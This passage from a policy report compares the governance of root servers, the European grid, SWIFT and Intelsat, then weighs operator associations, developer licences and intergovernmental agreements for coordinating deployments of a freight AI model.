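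Competition also weakened support for Intelsat among other rich countries. Forethought explains that Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rates, so when rivals forced it to cut prices on busy routes, it also had to cut them for poorer countries, which would otherwise have paid much more. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law calling for full privatisation, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A small treaty body, ITSO, still exists to ensure that the company meets its public-service duties. Its *Coordinator Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2026) describes its efforts to obtain a new agreement from SES, the satellite company taking over Intelsat for $3.1 billion.

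The table sets out the four networks' answers, with Intelsat as it was under the 1971 treaty.

| | Root servers | Continental grid | SWIFT | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Twelve operators; no procedure for new ones | Transmission operators that meet technical conditions | Banks and other eligible financial institutions | Any state in the International Telecommunication Union |
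| Who pays | Each operator, for itself | Each operator, mostly from electricity charges | Users, through fees; members also buy shares | Members, in proportion to use; all users pay charges |
| Votes | None on the file's contents; a council is planned | EU rules: consensus, or a majority of states and population | Shares follow use; leading countries nominate most directors | Board: by use, up to 40%; assembly: one per state |
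| Checks | Signatures on the data; no formal check of operators | Meters at borders; national regulators | Yearly security declarations; central banks oversee SWIFT | Approval and monitoring of ground stations |
| Sanction | None | National penalties; otherwise mostly pressure | Report to supervisors; disconnection | Suspension or expulsion |
| Leaving | No agreed procedure | Possible after long technical preparation | Allowed, but substitutes are limited | Three months' notice |
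| State with most power over it | United States | Each government over its own operator | Belgium and the EU by law; the United States through the dollar | United States, as host and largest user |
| Test | Ukraine's request to cut off Russia, 2022 | Serbia–Kosovo shortfall, 2018 | American pressure over Iranian banks, 2018 | American approval of rival systems, 1984 |
| Outcome | ICANN refused | Clocks ran slow for weeks; operators restored the time | SWIFT suspended the banks | Rivals entered; Intelsat became a company in 2001 |

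### What carries over to AI

These networks carry standard signals, so their rules are fairly easy to check. A root server's answer either matches the file or doesn't, and a meter shows how much power crossed a border. But two deployments of the freight model can both follow every rule and still judge a cargo notice differently, so a body coordinating AI deployments would have to check narrower things, such as whether a member answers its emergency telephone, records its model version and reads a set of test documents correctly.

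Those checks would also need frequent revision, because a model may change several times a year, whereas the grid's target frequency has been 50 hertz for decades. The founding agreement should therefore specify how the body chooses its tests and leave the tests themselves to technical staff.

Expulsion from a body that coordinates AI deployments would be a weaker threat than expulsion from SWIFT. A bank cut off from SWIFT struggles to make payments abroad, but a freight forwarder expelled from the AI body would keep its model and usually its customers. For expulsion to deter members, the body would have to control something they want, such as early warnings of faults or an identity credential that ports accept.

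Banks are rivals, but they can share SWIFT because it carries their messages without deciding what they charge. Forwarders are rivals too, and a shared body could work for them in the same way if it handled faults, identities and incident numbers and did not deal with prices or capacity.

Intelsat based both payments and votes on use, so a member that claimed more use to gain votes would also owe more money. This link is worth copying, except that each company should probably have one vote on safety rules, because running more copies of one model does not add independent judges. If the freight companies' body cost $60,000 a year, the forwarder would pay $40,000, the port operator $15,000 and the broker $5,000. Intelsat could measure traffic on its own satellites, but nobody outside the broker's office can count the broker's instances, so fees could be based on declared use.

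Huston's proposal for the root zone would also suit a list of incidents or revoked credentials. The body could sign the list and let members in every country keep a complete copy. If a government closed the office, members would still have the list and could detect any alteration. The government could still press the staff to add or omit an entry in the next edition. SWIFT's experience shows that a neutral headquarters offers limited protection, so members should also ask which country's cloud services, chips and banks the body depends on.

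### An operators' body or conditions in the licence

Operators could start a voluntary body without waiting for governments. The protocol foundations already bring many of the companies together, but they maintain message formats and do not supervise deployments. Within months, a forwarders' association could be keeping the emergency contacts, totalling the error counts and circulating test documents.

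Such a body has weak sanctions. A careless operator can decline to join, or leave when the rules become burdensome, and its deployment will keep making the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues find some coordination gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

Supporters can answer that the members' customers may impose a sanction. If ports, insurers and large shippers required membership, a forwarder that left would lose business, even though the association could not fine it. Admission would have to be open on published terms, because rivals that shut a competitor out of a necessary service may break competition law. This answer works in freight, where a few ports deal with many forwarders, but less well for a company whose agents deal mostly with the public.

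The developer can reach operators that would never join an association, because anyone who lawfully uses its weights needs its licence. The licence for the freight model could require each operator to register a contact, report serious faults and, within 30 days of a safety notice, either install the fix or stop using the affected function. The same duties would apply to the broker and the forwarder in every country where a court would enforce the licence.

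Having the developer run the arrangement would give a private company the power to write rules for thousands of others. The developer might require reports that reveal its customers' business, or set conditions that favour its own hosting service. Its home government could also press it to exclude certain countries. Operators would have no vote, and some of them compete with the developer.

The developer could limit this power by promising not to change the terms for weights already published, and by letting a board that includes operators approve the terms for later versions. Dissatisfied operators could also switch to another model, although retraining and testing a replacement takes months. These limits make a licence more acceptable, but they don't make it easier to enforce against operators that run their own copies. A licence is therefore best for duties that most operators would accept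 if asked, such as registering for warnings.

### National institutes or an agreement between states

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models. Ten members founded a network of these institutes in November 2024, including Singapore, the EU, Britain and the United States, but not China or Brazil. Some members have since tested AI agents together in several languages. For the freight model, a Singaporean institute could run the test documents on the port operator's version while a European one tested the forwarder's, and each could accept the other's results.

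Intergovernmental procedure may be too slow for this arrangement. If the institutes need a year to agree on a test, the developer may have replaced the model twice by then. The root server group met for four years about a system that changes far less, which partly supports this worry.

The institutes need to negotiate only the method. Once they share the test software, each can run it on a new version of the AI system in days and publish the result without asking the others. Similarly, the power grid's reserves respond in seconds under rules that took years to write. The institutes would still need a regulator or a customer to act on a bad result, because most of them cannot order an operator to stop.

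Britain is seeking a political agreement above this technical work. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in;
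- developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of malicious users.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. The proposal does not yet specify who would vote, pay or punish a violation. It also focuses on developers, so it would help the broker learn of a fault in the original model but would not necessarily require the broker to report a fault in its retrained copy.

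The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), adopted on 2 September, sets objectives that companies and research institutions support voluntarily. All members, including China and Russia, backed the American framework, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that the framework favours existing regulators over new ones. The United States had earlier rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, according to Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*. Common standards and incident reports could fit within that position, but a new international regulator probably couldn't.

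Forethought has considered a much larger role for states, in which they would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together under an arrangement like Intelsat's. By AGI it means a system that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant intellectual tasks. It argues that Intelsat, by reaching global coverage five years after its founding, shows such a project is possible, and that shared control could benefit both the United States and its allies. It also lists important differences: AGI would matter more to armed forces, private companies lead its development, and the United States depends on allies for parts of the chip supply. It leaves open whether building AGI through one international project is desirable.

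A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and keeps the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A monopoly would let one institution hold the weights and update every deployment. But it would not affect the downloadable models that operators already have, and it would require halting commercial work that governments currently encourage.

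Smaller states have reason to object to both the compact and the joint project. Germany and Brazil belong to the G20, but Singapore and Vietnam, which the container in the freight example passes through, don't. Forethought suggests that a few allies negotiate first and offer wider membership later, perhaps with limited access to the technology. The United States left developing countries out of the first Intelsat talks partly because it expected them to demand equal votes.

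The case for starting with a few members is that they can reach an agreement sooner and admit others later. Intelsat's founders reached their interim agreement in two years, and it committed them to negotiate permanent terms open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union. Those terms later cut the American share of the vote and gave each state an equal voice in the assembly. Smaller states can meanwhile put their case in the United Nations' dialogue on AI, which holds its next session in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Singapore would be in a stronger position if the Manchester Compact also committed its members in writing to open membership and renegotiate the votes by a set date.
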